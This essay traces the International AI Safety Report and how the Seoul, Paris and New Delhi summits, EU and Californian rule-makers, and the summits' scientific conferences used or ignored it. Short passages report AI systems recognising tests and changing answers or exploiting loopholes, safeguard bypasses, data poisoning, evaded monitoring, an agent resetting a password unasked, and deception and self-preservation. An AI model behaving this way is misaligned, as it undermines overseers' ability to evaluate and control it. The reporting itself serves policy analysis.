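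The first update, on 15 October 2025, dealt with capabilities and what they meant for risks. Leading systems could solve over 60 percent of a set of real software engineering problems, up from about 40 percent at the start of the year and none at the start of 2024. PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) added that performance had risen to over 70 percent since the writers finalised the text. The shorter format had reduced the gap between the text and current capabilities, but the figure was still out of date by the time of the press release.

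Two other findings were more important for governments. Several developers had released new models with extra safeguards because they couldn't rule out that the models would help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Models also increasingly showed awareness of being tested and changed their answers in response. If a model behaves differently during a test, a good result is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use.

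The second update followed on 25 November and covered safeguards and risk management. According to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025), skilled attackers could still get past a model's safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. An attacker could also compromise a model by inserting as few as 250 malicious documents into its training data. The number of companies with risk management frameworks had more than doubled in 2025, but nobody knew how well these worked in practice. In the foreword, Bengio (*International AI Safety Report 2025*, 2025) wrote that it was often uncertain how well current measures prevented harm.

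Officials could read the updates well before the New Delhi declaration reached its final drafts. No full edition had been available that early in the drafting of a summit text. Producing the updates may also have made the 2026 edition harder to complete. Planning for that edition lasted from February to July 2025, and its evidence cut-off came at the end of November. The team produced both updates in the last seven weeks before the cut-off, when it presumably also had to write and review the full edition.

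The updates didn't shorten the full edition's delay either. It came out about two months after its cut-off, a slightly longer gap than for the edition that o3 had overtaken. The series has also remained tied to the summits. Both updates came out in the roughly four months before the New Delhi summit, and Bengio called the first a "bridge" to the full edition due before that summit. The updates seem to have stopped after February 2026, although the sixteen-month gap before the Geneva summit would be the obvious time for them.

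### What the 2026 edition found

In the second full edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported that general-purpose AI had kept improving, especially in mathematics, programming and working autonomously. Leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but still failed at some tasks that look easy, such as counting objects in an image or recovering from a basic mistake during a long task. At least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, but in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America probably less than a tenth of the population did.

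The press release made a stronger claim than the report on one point. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) mentioned tasks of "multiple hours". Both can be true, because a system that fails often can still complete some long tasks, but a journalist who read only the release would have seen only the much higher figure.

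The three full-length texts cover many of the same risks, so their summaries show how the evidence changed in less than two years.

| Risk | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No substantial evidence that AI can automate sophisticated tasks | AI handles tasks of low and medium complexity and, with human help, has found an unknown flaw in widely used software | An AI agent finds 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software in one competition; criminals and state-linked groups use AI in their operations |
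| Biological weapons | No strong evidence that current systems pose this risk | In tests, one system sometimes plans better than experts with internet access; one company raises its risk rating from low to medium | Several developers add safeguards because they can't rule out that their models would help novices |
| Loss of control | Broad agreement that current systems lack the necessary abilities | The same agreement, with modest progress towards such abilities | Current systems still lack the abilities, but more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them |

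Bengio and colleagues found no effect on overall employment so far, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. Twelve companies had published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to make some of it a legal requirement. The International AI Safety Report recommended no particular safeguard but reported that several layers of protection work better than one, and it added a section on how societies can absorb the harm when safeguards fail.

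The International AI Safety Report describes disagreement among experts about the pace of progress. To make this uncertainty more useful, it also includes forecasts prepared with the Forecasting Research Institute and four OECD scenarios for the period to 2030. The scenarios range from stagnation to accelerating improvement. They don't narrow the range much, but officials can check a policy against each one.

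### The move to "emerging risks"

The 2026 edition is about a third shorter than its predecessor, mainly because Bengio and colleagues narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", which they define as risks arising at the frontier of AI capabilities. It drops the sections on bias, environmental damage, privacy, copyright, market concentration and the global divide in AI research. It adds a section on human autonomy, including the possibility that people who rely on AI lose some of their ability to think critically.

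Bengio wrote in his foreword that the scope was narrowed because careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is greatest, and because a narrower report would complement other work, including that of the UN's new scientific panel. The International AI Safety Report also cited the Bletchley Declaration, which had singled out risks at the frontier while recognising wider concerns such as fairness and privacy. The narrower scope returned the series to its original mandate, which had asked for a narrow review of frontier AI.

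The boundary is hard to defend in some cases. Bengio and colleagues kept a section on AI-generated content used for fraud, blackmail and fake sexual images. These harms are serious and well documented, but much of this abuse doesn't require the most capable models. Bias is also well documented, including in general-purpose models, but it no longer has a section. Anyone who complained in 2023 that extreme risks were crowding out present ones could find some support in the new contents list, although it still includes reliability, jobs and deepfakes.

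The report's scope also narrowed while the summits' agendas had grown broader since Bletchley, so its subjects were evidently not chosen to please the host. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) counts 29 countries that nominated panel members, one fewer than before, and its list no longer includes the United States.

India's minister for electronics and information technology, Ashwini Vaishnaw, still wrote a foreword. He said that AI safety was closely tied to inclusion for India and the Global South, and he called for fair access to computing power and data. The 2025 edition had covered unequal access to computing power in its section on the research divide, which was one of the sections Bengio and colleagues had just removed.

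## What the Seoul, Paris and New Delhi summits did with the report

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report so that later summits could start from the same evidence. They named it in two of their Seoul texts but not in the Paris statement or the New Delhi declaration, though each had far more endorsers than the Seoul texts.

| Text | Latest full-length edition at the time | Endorsers | Names the report? | Risks it names |
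|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul leaders' statement of intent, 21 May 2024 | Interim report | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | None in particular |
| Seoul ministers' statement, 22 May 2024 | Interim report | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Chemical and biological weapons, evasion of human oversight |
| Paris statement, 11 February 2025 | First full report | 58 countries, the EU, the African Union Commission and other organisations | No | Damage to "information integrity" |
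| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Second full report | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | No | None |

### Seoul

The interim report was published four days before the Seoul summit opened. The UK government says it was presented there, but its web page doesn't give the session, the audience or the length of the presentation. Many of the officials probably already knew the contents through their nominees on the panel.

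The leaders at Seoul received the report more warmly than those at any later summit. In the UK Government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), they listed it as an example of the assessments they would use "to guide and align our respective policies, where appropriate". The phrase "where appropriate" left each government free to ignore it. They already called it the International AI Safety Report, a title Bengio first used on a cover eight months later.

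The ministers were less enthusiastic the next day. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), they "note the publication" of the interim report, which in diplomatic language does not imply agreement with it. One paragraph earlier, they "commend" South Korea and the UK for their work as co-chairs. But they also resolve to work together on future reports of this kind and look forward to the final version before the Paris summit.

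The ministers wanted to use this research to turn their shared understanding of the risks into "empirically grounded, proactive measures", including the thresholds for severe risk that they planned to propose before Paris. The full report came out on time and could have supplied evidence for these, but the ministers never published the thresholds.

The interim report may have prompted the ministers' call for more data on the dangers of AI agents. Bengio had found broad agreement that current systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control, so better evidence about more capable systems was an obvious next step. But the UK co-hosted the summit and housed the report's secretariat in its safety institute, so the same officials may have influenced both texts.

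### Bengio and Fu Ying in Paris

The UK government also records a presentation of the full report at the Paris summit, again without naming the session or saying how long it lasted. Bengio was much more visible at the side events than at the summit itself. There were about 100 of them over some ten days, and Laura Caroli of CSIS found him "omnipresent" there.

One of these was a forum held by the Tony Blair Institute, the former British prime minister's policy organisation. Bengio spoke in a session called "Advancing the Science of AI Safety" with Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study and Fu Ying, a Tsinghua University academic and former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs and ambassador to the UK. According to the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*, Fu thanked him for the "very, very long" report and said that the Chinese translation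 ran to about 400 pages and that she hadn't finished reading it.

OpenUK's *AI Openness Report* (2025), which the open-source organisation published during the summit, gives a harsher version of the joke and credits Fu Ying with the verdict "TL:DR" ("too long, didn't read"). Her own institute's account is friendlier. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), she told the audience that the report had received much attention in China. She found one statement particularly thought-provoking, that the decisions of societies and governments would determine which path AI takes. Somebody had translated the report into Chinese within two weeks of its publication, which suggests real interest. The UK's official Chinese version was only a summary and came out after the summit.

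Fu and Bengio then argued about open source. Fu thought that people could find and fix problems more easily in open systems, and that the secrecy of the largest companies "makes people nervous". Bengio objected that criminals could misuse open systems, but conceded that safety problems were easier to spot in the Chinese assistant DeepSeek, whose developer had released the model, than in ChatGPT. Governments had commissioned the report to inform such discussions among themselves, but this one was between a scientist and a retired diplomat at a private institute's forum.

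### What governments signed on 11 February

Governments dealt with safety mainly in one short paragraph near the end of the Paris statement. In the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), they praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits as "essential in progressing international cooperation on AI safety" and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They then promised to continue work on AI's risks to information integrity and on AI transparency. The paragraph doesn't mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, although the report had a section on each. Elsewhere, "safe" appears in a list of adjectives, and safety is one of many questions for "global reflection", along with linguistic diversity and intellectual property.

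The governments that signed the Paris statement named science as one of three principles behind their actions, together with solutions and policy standards, but they didn't refer to any scientific findings. The one scientific body they named, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, didn't exist yet. UN members had agreed in the Global Digital Compact to create it, and the signatories reaffirmed that commitment.

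The governments did ask for more evidence on two subjects. They welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, to be run with the International Energy Agency, and wanted a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. The report had covered the labour market and the environment, so they could have cited it here without endorsing fears about superhuman AI.

The Canadian list includes 58 countries, among them China, India, Japan and every EU member state, plus the EU and the African Union Commission. The Digital Watch Observatory's copy adds organisations such as the UN, the OECD and UNESCO. It also lists Estonia twice and leaves out Cambodia, which may help to explain why published totals differ. The EU, the UN and the OECD all had seats on the report's Expert Advisory Panel, so they must have known about the report.

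In Seoul, ministers from 27 countries said they looked forward to the final report. Twenty-one of those countries, including France, later endorsed the Paris statement, which doesn't mention the report. The other six, including the UK and the United States, didn't sign the statement.

### Why the UK refused to sign

The UK had commissioned the report and provided its secretariat, but its official explanation for refusing to sign the statement did not cite the report's absence. A government spokesperson, quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, said the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and didn't sufficiently address harder questions about national security. Baroness Twycross, a minister, gave the same two reasons five months later in a letter to a member of the House of Lords. She added that the UK had agreed with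 much of the statement and had signed other agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity (Twycross, 2025).

Downing Street also thought the statement did not reflect British policy on "opportunity and security", and denied that Britain's refusal to sign had anything to do with the United States, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns*. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with.

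Within days, the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which fits its national security argument. The institute's staff continued to run the report's secretariat. According to Caroli, the US government reportedly disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateral cooperation and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Neither government had publicly asked for the statement to include more of Bengio's findings.

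### "Tools not rules"

In *What happened at the Paris AI Summit*, Alistair Knott complained that governments didn't even mention the report they had commissioned at Bletchley. Knott, a computer scientist at Victoria University of Wellington, attended several of the side events. At a workshop on the national AI safety institutes, he heard speakers call the summit "a wasted opportunity". They wanted to hear more about the report, and thought companies should have presented their safety procedures for outsiders to criticise. Caroli confirms that, although many companies had met their Seoul commitments, none presented its safety framework at the summit. They used the stage to show new products instead.

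Bengio wrote on X as the summit ended that it had missed an opportunity to make leaders take the risks more seriously. Dario Amodei of Anthropic used similar words. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, regretted the "demotion of safety concerns to an afterthought" in Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025). Max Tegmark, a physicist whose Future of Life Institute had urged countries not to sign, accused the governments of ignoring a "scientific and political consensus" on the risks of smarter-than-human AI, according to Knott. Bengio's report had found less agreement among experts than Tegmark claimed.

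Other academics were more positive about Paris. Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who gave the opening keynote, found the summit "energizing" and wanted governments to follow "science, not science fiction". Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, argued in *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance* that leaders had failed to agree on how to govern AI, but they welcomed the statement's move away from the safety focus of the earlier summits. Not all of the disappointment with Paris was therefore about the report.

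OpenUK instead faulted the report, saying it was "somewhat out of kilter" with a summit that took a more pragmatic approach and "looked to tools not rules". "Tools not rules" was the slogan of ROOST, a safety-tools non-profit that launched at the summit with about $30 million. OpenUK hoped that developers would manage risks with software that anyone can inspect and use, and that fewer restrictive laws would be needed.

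The contrast doesn't fit the report very well. Bengio's mandate ruled out policy recommendations, so the report doesn't call for rules, and much of it covers technical methods for testing AI and preventing harm. OpenUK itself acknowledged the report's extensive discussion of open weights. Better tools would still require evidence about which dangers they should address and how often they fail. According to the report, moderately skilled users can often get around the monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

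Knott made the opposite complaint in *A summary of what's in the 2025 International AI Safety Report*. He praised the science but thought the report should have given governments concrete advice, such as which transparency laws to enact and how to fund enforcement agencies. He suggested, half-jokingly, that this might be why the Paris statement didn't refer to it. He has a point, since diplomats can put a proposal into a draft more easily than a survey of evidence. But the governments had forbidden recommendations at Bletchley, and 30 countries would have found it harder to support a report that made them. They would also have had to negotiate its contents, and Bengio could have lost his final say.

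### The organisers' account

The French organisers described the Paris summit as the next step after the report. In the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, they divided their work on trust in AI into science, solutions and standards. They wrote that Bletchley had started an effort to establish "a solid scientific consensus on artificial intelligence", and that it was now time to develop open technical tools and common standards. On this view, the summit didn't need to discuss findings that governments already had.

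This is less convincing because the science wasn't settled. Bengio had just had to add a last-minute note to cover o3, and he and his colleagues couldn't agree whether progress would be slow or extremely rapid. According to techUK's *AI Action Summit: Day 4*, Anne Bouverot, Macron's envoy, opened the summit by citing Marie Curie and telling the audience that understanding should guide them instead of fear. She also wanted to move from science fiction to practical uses. A survey of what researchers know and don't know would have been very useful for the understanding she called for.

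The organisers' better argument was that many countries had been left out. By their count, only seven countries took part in all the main international AI initiatives, and 119 took part in none. More than 700 people joined the summit's five working groups, and the organisers also consulted 800 companies and civil society organisations. Many of those consulted didn't want to be "passive consumers" of AI. A government with little computing power and no large AI company has good reason to ask first who will have access to the technology. But its country can still suffer a cyberattack or an epidemic that someone else's model made possible, so the report remained relevant to it despite the wider agenda.

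In the press kit, France had also promised to deal with the severe risks, with results on cybersecurity and serious malicious use and a review of the companies' voluntary commitments. The UK did sign an agreement on cybersecurity. But the review the critics had hoped for, in which companies would explain their frameworks in public, did not take place on stage.

The broad agenda also left little time for any one subject. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by Singh and Verdier, the Indian and French co-chairs of the summit's working group on governance, describes seven months of work by 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups. In the group's map of the issues that governance should cover, safety shares an entry with robustness and security, and the other entries range from human rights to market structure.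 The co-chairs call the discussion of how countries' standards could work together "inconclusive". The group also compiled a review of existing initiatives but didn't publish it, because the co-chairs couldn't verify what the organisations had written about themselves.

### New Delhi

The two Key Updates gave officials more time to use the report's findings before the New Delhi summit. Even the second full edition, which has a foreword by India's technology minister, came out a week before EU delegations received the revised draft of the declaration. But the draft that the Council of the EU circulated doesn't name the report, and the final text is almost identical to that draft.

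The closest thing to a reference in the final version, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), is in the section on secure and trusted AI, where the governments note that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". They also recognise the importance of industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks". The declaration does not contain the words "safety" or "risk".

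The New Delhi declaration's section on science concerns the use of AI in research. Governments took note of a voluntary network of institutions that would share AI research capabilities across regions. In Seoul, leaders had wanted to advance "the science of AI safety", meaning research on AI itself. A government could support both, but the New Delhi text includes only the use of AI in research.

The Indian ministry's final list of endorsers has 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a few more than when the declaration came out. The UK, the United States, China, Russia and Iran are all on it. A text that all of them could accept was unlikely to include much about contested dangers. The United States was also no longer on the list of countries nominating members to the report's panel, so India might have lost an important signature by naming the report,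 though there is no public evidence that anyone proposed doing so.

*Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), from Andrew Ng's education company DeepLearning.AI, welcomed a decisive shift from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits. But the hazards in Bengio's second edition weren't all theoretical. They included criminals and state-linked groups already using AI in cyber operations.

### Use in laws and official guidance

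A long synthesis of evidence is more useful to people who draft rules than to leaders at a two-day meeting, because the drafters have to define the risks a law will cover and defend their choices when companies object.

The report is most closely connected to regulation through the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with binding duties under the AI Act. Bengio chaired the working group on technical measures against systemic risks, and Daniel Privitera, the lead writer of the report's January 2025 edition, was one of his vice-chairs. Marietje Schaake, a senior adviser to the report, chaired the group on companies' internal risk management.

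The code requires developers of the most capable models to assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. All four have close counterparts in the report. But European legislators had settled the Act before the interim report came out, and one of the Act's recitals lists several of the same dangers. The recital also repeats the Bletchley Declaration's phrase about unintended issues of control "relating to alignment with human intent", which seems to have reached the law independently of the report.

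California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill in September 2024 and asked a group of experts, led by Fei-Fei Li and two colleagues, for advice. In June 2025 the group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which cited Bengio's report and followed its division of risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects. Rishi Bommasani, one of the Californian report's lead writers, had also belonged to Bengio's writing group. Legislators then drew on the experts' recommendations for the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The International AI Safety Report's link to the law is therefore indirect, and the law's main ideas, such as published safety frameworks and protection for whistleblowers, were circulating before the first edition of Bengio's report.

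Researchers have also used the report to plan their own work. In April 2025, more than 100 participants met in Singapore with its government's support and produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. The document explicitly builds on Bengio's report and sets out research on assessing AI systems, developing trustworthy ones and controlling them after deployment. It is closer to what the ministers in Seoul had asked for than anything in the Paris or New Delhi texts, though it commits no government to fund the research.

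The report has probably influenced this kind of detailed work more than it has influenced the summits since Seoul. It is harder to judge how much of that influence came from the report itself and how much from its contributors. The Commission might well have chosen Bengio to help draft its code even if he had never chaired the report, and he would have brought the same views. The Californian example is better evidence of the report's own influence. Li wanted policy based on science instead of science fiction, and she could cite a text on AI risk by Bengio because Narayanan, Kapoor and other critics of the more alarming claims had also worked on it.

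## Scientific conferences organised for the host: Paris 2025 and New Delhi 2026

France and India each included a scientific conference in the official programme of their summit. This gives researchers unusually easy access to ministers, who attend in person. But the host also decides who speaks and about what, either directly or through institutions it funds.

The French conference, the Science Days, took place on 6 and 7 February 2025 at Institut Polytechnique de Paris (IP Paris), a group of engineering schools outside the city. The general chair was Michael Jordan, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley and at Inria, France's national computing institute. The local chair was Eric Moulines of École Polytechnique. IP Paris' *AI, Science and Society* called the conference a "key part" of the summit. All ten members of its scientific committee had posts at French institutions, and seven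 belonged to research clusters that the state supports under its national AI strategy. Moulines' cluster, Hi! PARIS, had won €70 million in a government competition, according to École Polytechnique (2025).

IP Paris' *Science Sheds Light on the Debate at the AI Action Summit* (2025) gives the organisers' count as 94 speakers and more than 3,800 participants. Anne Bouverot, President Macron's envoy for the summit, opened the conference, and three ministers attended over the two days. Dawn's *Scientists' conference kicks off global AI summit in Paris* (2025) quotes her telling the audience that "science can help us think through this revolution". IP Paris' president, Thierry Coulhon, a former adviser to Macron, told the researchers that they had a duty to supply the world's leaders with ideas and questions from their field.

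### Jordan on markets and AGI

The theme was collective intelligence. In his introduction to IP Paris' *Program*, Jordan wrote that intelligence is social as well as cognitive, because it arises from how people, communities and institutions interact. He wanted AI to strengthen this kind of intelligence, and wanted AI researchers to learn from economists and other scientists who study how large groups behave.

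This led to his best-known remark at the conference, that governments should regulate systems of people and software "at the level of their equilibria" rather than at the level of the algorithms. An equilibrium is a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour.

A few months later, Jordan's *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI* (2025) gave the example of an online platform that offers people access to credit for a fee. The fee doesn't cover the platform's costs, so it also sells users' data to market researchers. Users dislike losing their privacy, so the platform can add random noise to the data before selling them, but buyers pay less for noisy data.

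As an invented example, suppose the platform earns €1 per user in fees and spends €2. Buyers would pay €3 for exact data, but then no users would join. They would pay €1.50 for slightly noisy data, which users accept, so the platform makes 50 cents per user and adds the noise without being legally required to. If a regulator then demanded so much noise that buyers paid only 50 cents, the platform would lose 50 cents per user and close, and its users would lose access to credit. A regulator who inspected only the software would find nothing wrong in either case, because the rule's success depends on how the platform, buyers and users respond.

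Competition doesn't necessarily help the users either. *On Three-Layer Data Markets* (Fallah, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) gives conditions under which a second platform benefits the data buyer but leaves the user no better off. Regulators therefore may not be able to rely on competition to protect privacy.

This approach suits credit, advertising and recorded music, where harm comes from the ordinary behaviour of many people. It is less useful for a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, because a single user can cause a disaster and the market may look healthy until then. It also requires the regulator to know roughly what each participant wants, which is hard to find out when a product is new.

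Jordan also criticised the idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that would surpass people in every area. He called Sam Altman's and Dario Amodei's claims that it was close "hype and hysteria". According to HEC Paris' *Are We All Wrong About AI?*, he also said that the race to build the biggest language model was "going to ruin us". His main argument was that no central system could know what to tell people to do, because what they want depends on their situation and on their dealings with others. He explains in his paper that more data wouldn't solve this, because people often have good reasons to keep what they know to themselves.

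This is a good argument against an all-knowing machine that plans everyone's life. But people are just as ignorant of one another's minds, so it doesn't show that machines will stay less capable than people. Jordan didn't claim that they will, and said that AGI "will happen someday". The organisers still reported a consensus that AGI might never arrive in its classical form, which went further than their chair did.

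### LeCun and Allen

Yann LeCun, then at Meta, raised the more technical objection that "we are never going to reach human intelligence by training AI on text alone". He gave the example of a four-year-old, who has taken in more data through the eyes than the largest language models have through text. The optic nerves have about two million fibres, each carrying roughly one byte per second, so a child awake for eleven hours a day would receive more than 100 trillion bytes in four years. But much of this data is repetitive, because one moment looks much like the next, and children born blind also develop human intelligence. The comparison still shows that children learn very differently from language models.

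LeCun also warned of "exponential divergence". A language model writes one word at a time, so an early mistake can cause more mistakes later in the answer. If each word had an independent 1 percent chance of causing an unrecoverable error, a 100-word answer would have only about a 37 percent chance of being correct. But models can recover from some errors, especially when they work through a problem in steps, so the real chance is higher.

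He wanted researchers to build "world models" instead, systems that learn from images and other sensory data to predict how a situation will develop. These systems should also have lasting memory, be able to plan and be "safe by design". He told the students in the audience that anyone interested in human-level AI shouldn't work on language models. A year later, the second full edition of Bengio's safety report recorded gold-medal results in mathematics by AI systems. These results make his career advice look poor, but they don't refute his claim about human-level intelligence, because the same systems still failed at some easy tasks.

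Other speakers shared parts of this view. According to Correia in *AI, Science, and Society*, Eric Xing, president of an AI university in Abu Dhabi, argued that language models predict words without understanding them and can't handle skills that are hard to put into words, such as swimming.

The Harvard political theorist Danielle Allen thought governments should "go beyond mere AI safety" and ask how AI could serve citizens and strengthen democracy. Alfonso Mateos Vicente, a master's student at École Polytechnique, gives some of her reasons in a report reprinted on NetEase as *人工智能行动峰会巴黎理工分会场*. It is one attendee's account, so its quotations need some caution. Allen reportedly said that society should choose a path for AI instead of waiting for something to go wrong, called for more public investment and less concentrated power, and compared AGI to the moon, which belongs to everyone. Her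 position is compatible with safety work, since a democracy can hardly steer a technology it can't control, but a minister who wanted to talk less about safety could easily have quoted her.

IP Paris reports that a majority of the scientists favoured open models, and HEC Paris calls it a consensus, though neither mentions a vote. The main reason was fear that a few companies would gain too much power. LeCun said that a handful of firms on the American West Coast or in China couldn't be allowed to control culture and knowledge, and worried that geopolitical rivalry might lead governments to ban open releases. David Cox of IBM argued that companies need to adapt models to their own purposes, which is easier when the software is open.

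The speakers disagreed more about regulation. In a fireside chat on the first evening, Jordan reportedly argued that regulating early only makes things harder. The mathematician Stéphane Mallat replied that regulation was inevitable and that without it a few monopolies would decide everyone's future. Asuman Özdağlar of MIT wanted rules that make AI systems easier to understand, since a doctor can't do much with an unexplained prediction.

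### Who spoke about extreme risk

On the afternoon of the Paris conference's second day, Yoshua Bengio presented the International AI Safety Report, published the week before, and covered malicious use, malfunctions and risks to society as a whole. ELLIS (2025), a European network of AI researchers, lists a plenary and a roundtable on the report, in which the computer scientist Nuria Oliver also took part. This may be the presentation that the UK government says took place at the Paris summit. If so, that presentation was mostly to fellow researchers, four days before the leaders' summit ended.

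He was the only plenary speaker well known for warning about loss of control. The symposia covered subjects such as health, mathematics, language models and sustainability, and the one on trustworthy AI was about fairness and privacy. Researchers who wanted to hear more about extreme risks could go to the conference of IASEAI, the association for safe and ethical AI, which met in Paris on the same two days.

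Ece Kamar, who studies AI agents, also described one that had started going through online security procedures to reset a password without being asked. According to the student's report on NetEase, the economist Philippe Aghion said in the closing roundtable that true agents didn't exist yet and that people still had to check AI's ethical decisions. Bengio later called it wishful thinking to treat such systems as mere tools. He and Aghion disagreed more about timing than about the need for human control.

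### From the lecture hall to the Grand Palais

IP Paris claims that the conference "paved the way" for the debates at the summit, but its account mentions no report, joint statement or delegate that carried the scientists' conclusions to the leaders. The organisers put the talks on YouTube and IP Paris published interviews with several of the speakers, which are useful to students, but a minister would have needed a summary.

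A summary would also have come too late for the summit's main text, the Paris statement, which all EU member states had approved by 19:09 on 6 February. Jordan, LeCun and Mallat had started their fireside chat about an hour earlier, and Bengio and Allen spoke the next day.

Sustainability looks like the most promising subject for influence. An official from the French ecology ministry moderated the first roundtable, on where the largest models were heading. Cox warned there that AI could need more energy than the world produces by 2035 or 2040 if its demand kept growing as it had. That extrapolation mostly shows that the growth can't continue. The second day included a symposium on AI and the environment. David Rolnick compared the huge models in the headlines to elephants, and small specialised models, which often do a job with much less energy, to bees. Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face presented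 a score for comparing models' energy use.

The Paris statement did welcome an observatory on AI's energy use, and the Sustainable AI Coalition's *Feb 6-7* advertised the symposium on a website that did not yet have the summit's results. The symposium began at 9 a.m. on 7 February, nearly fourteen hours after the EU had finished voting, but researchers may well have influenced the passage on the observatory through earlier work with officials.

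On economics, too, Aghion told the conference that a few companies dominated cloud computing and AI chips, and that governments needed a strong competition policy. The Paris statement speaks of "avoiding market concentration". Aghion could have made this point without the Science Days, because he had served with Bouverot on the French government's AI commission, which reported in 2024. Two other speakers, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind and Gaël Varoquaux of Inria, had also served on it. According to Varoquaux (2025), *AI*, a set of lecture slides, the commission's 15 members included eight technology executives and four academics.

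Some speakers had even better access. LeCun, Bernhard Schölkopf and Francis Bach attended a dinner with Macron the evening before the conference, according to ELLIS. A conversation there could have affected what the president said in public, but it could hardly have changed a statement that EU countries were already voting on.

The mood at the summit only partly matched what the sceptics had said. Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025) found a consistent message that AI's opportunities were now far greater than its threats. This fits Jordan and LeCun's doubts about the talk of imminent superhuman machines. But they had also criticised the race to build ever larger language models, and the summit celebrated enormous investments in AI, as France had planned well before either of them spoke.

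### Other academic meetings in Paris

Other researchers met in Paris that week outside the main scientific programme. The Participatory AI Research and Practice Symposium (PAIRS) was an independent side event on 8 February, after an online session on 30 January. Its organisers chose contributions through an open call for papers, and more than 200 people attended. They discussed how the public, including marginalised communities, could help develop, govern and resist AI. Davies, Colom and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory AI*, warned that badly run public consultation is worse than none. They wanted each consultation to address a particular model, rule or deployment that the public's answers could change, and suggested that citizens' assemblies could inform governments' decisions. On 11 February, the summit's last day, the Paris Institute for Advanced Study and Carnegie Mellon University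 held a workshop to give decision-makers a clearer view of AI's effects. The workshop had the summit's official label, as Paris IAS's *Insights Surrounding the Future Use and Consequence of AI in Practice* notes, but it took place when the decision-makers at the Grand Palais were about to leave.

### The New Delhi symposium

India kept closer control of its scientific event. The government organised the Research Symposium on AI and its Impact through the IndiaAI Mission, its national AI programme, according to IIIT Hyderabad's *Research Symposium on AI and its Impact (RSAI 2026)*. IIIT Hyderabad, a university specialising in information technology, was the event's "knowledge partner". The symposium took place on 18 February 2026 in the summit's main venue, the day before the leaders met.

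The symposium was also more open to unknown researchers in one respect. Sakshi Post's *India to host global research symposium on AI and its impact* (2025) reported that scientists from the Global South could propose posters if they had presented a paper at a leading AI conference in 2024 or 2025. This kept standards high, because reviewers had already judged the applicants' work, but it probably excluded people who study AI's social effects and publish elsewhere. IANS's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reported that the symposium attracted more than 250 submissions and that the organisers selected 30 posters for the Global South track. There were also showcases for international research and for Indian students.

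DQIndia's *India to champion edge AI solutions with real-world impact* (2026) reports that the four keynote speakers disagreed sharply. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that AGI was "on the horizon" but that AI still couldn't learn continuously, plan far ahead or perform consistently across tasks. LeCun, by then executive chairman of AMI Labs, replied that language models remained far from human-level intelligence. Wendy Hall of the University of Southampton spoke about countries' control over their own AI and fair access for the Global South.

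Bengio warned that AI's abilities were outpacing tests and safeguards. He described deception and signs of self-preservation in AI systems, and argued that such behaviour is often a side effect of current training methods. He wanted developers to move away from systems that pursue goals and imitate people, towards models based on scientific reasoning. LeCun still wanted world models, which could predict the consequences of an action and plan within fixed limits. The two have disagreed about AI's dangers for years, but in New Delhi both told the host that AI needed a different, more controllable design. A government could have based a research programme on that agreement without settling their dispute about the dangers.

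India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, seemed to invite something like this when he urged the participants "to offer concrete ideas on how to make AI safe". The official Abhishek Singh had promised in October that the symposium would connect research with policy, and the organisers expected it to help produce a roadmap. DQIndia's account of the day describes speeches and a shared sense of responsibility, but no recommendations to ministers and nobody chosen to present them. EU delegations had already received an almost final draft of the declaration eight days before the symposium.

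### Access in exchange for what?

Neither host seems to have told the scientists what to say. Jordan attacked the race for bigger models at a conference that opened an investment summit, and both hosts gave Bengio a prominent platform to warn of dangers that their declarations don't mention. The French and Indian governments had more influence over the choice of subjects and speakers. They could easily let the scientists speak freely because lectures commit nobody to anything, and a minister can hear Bengio and LeCun contradict each other on the same day without having to change policy.

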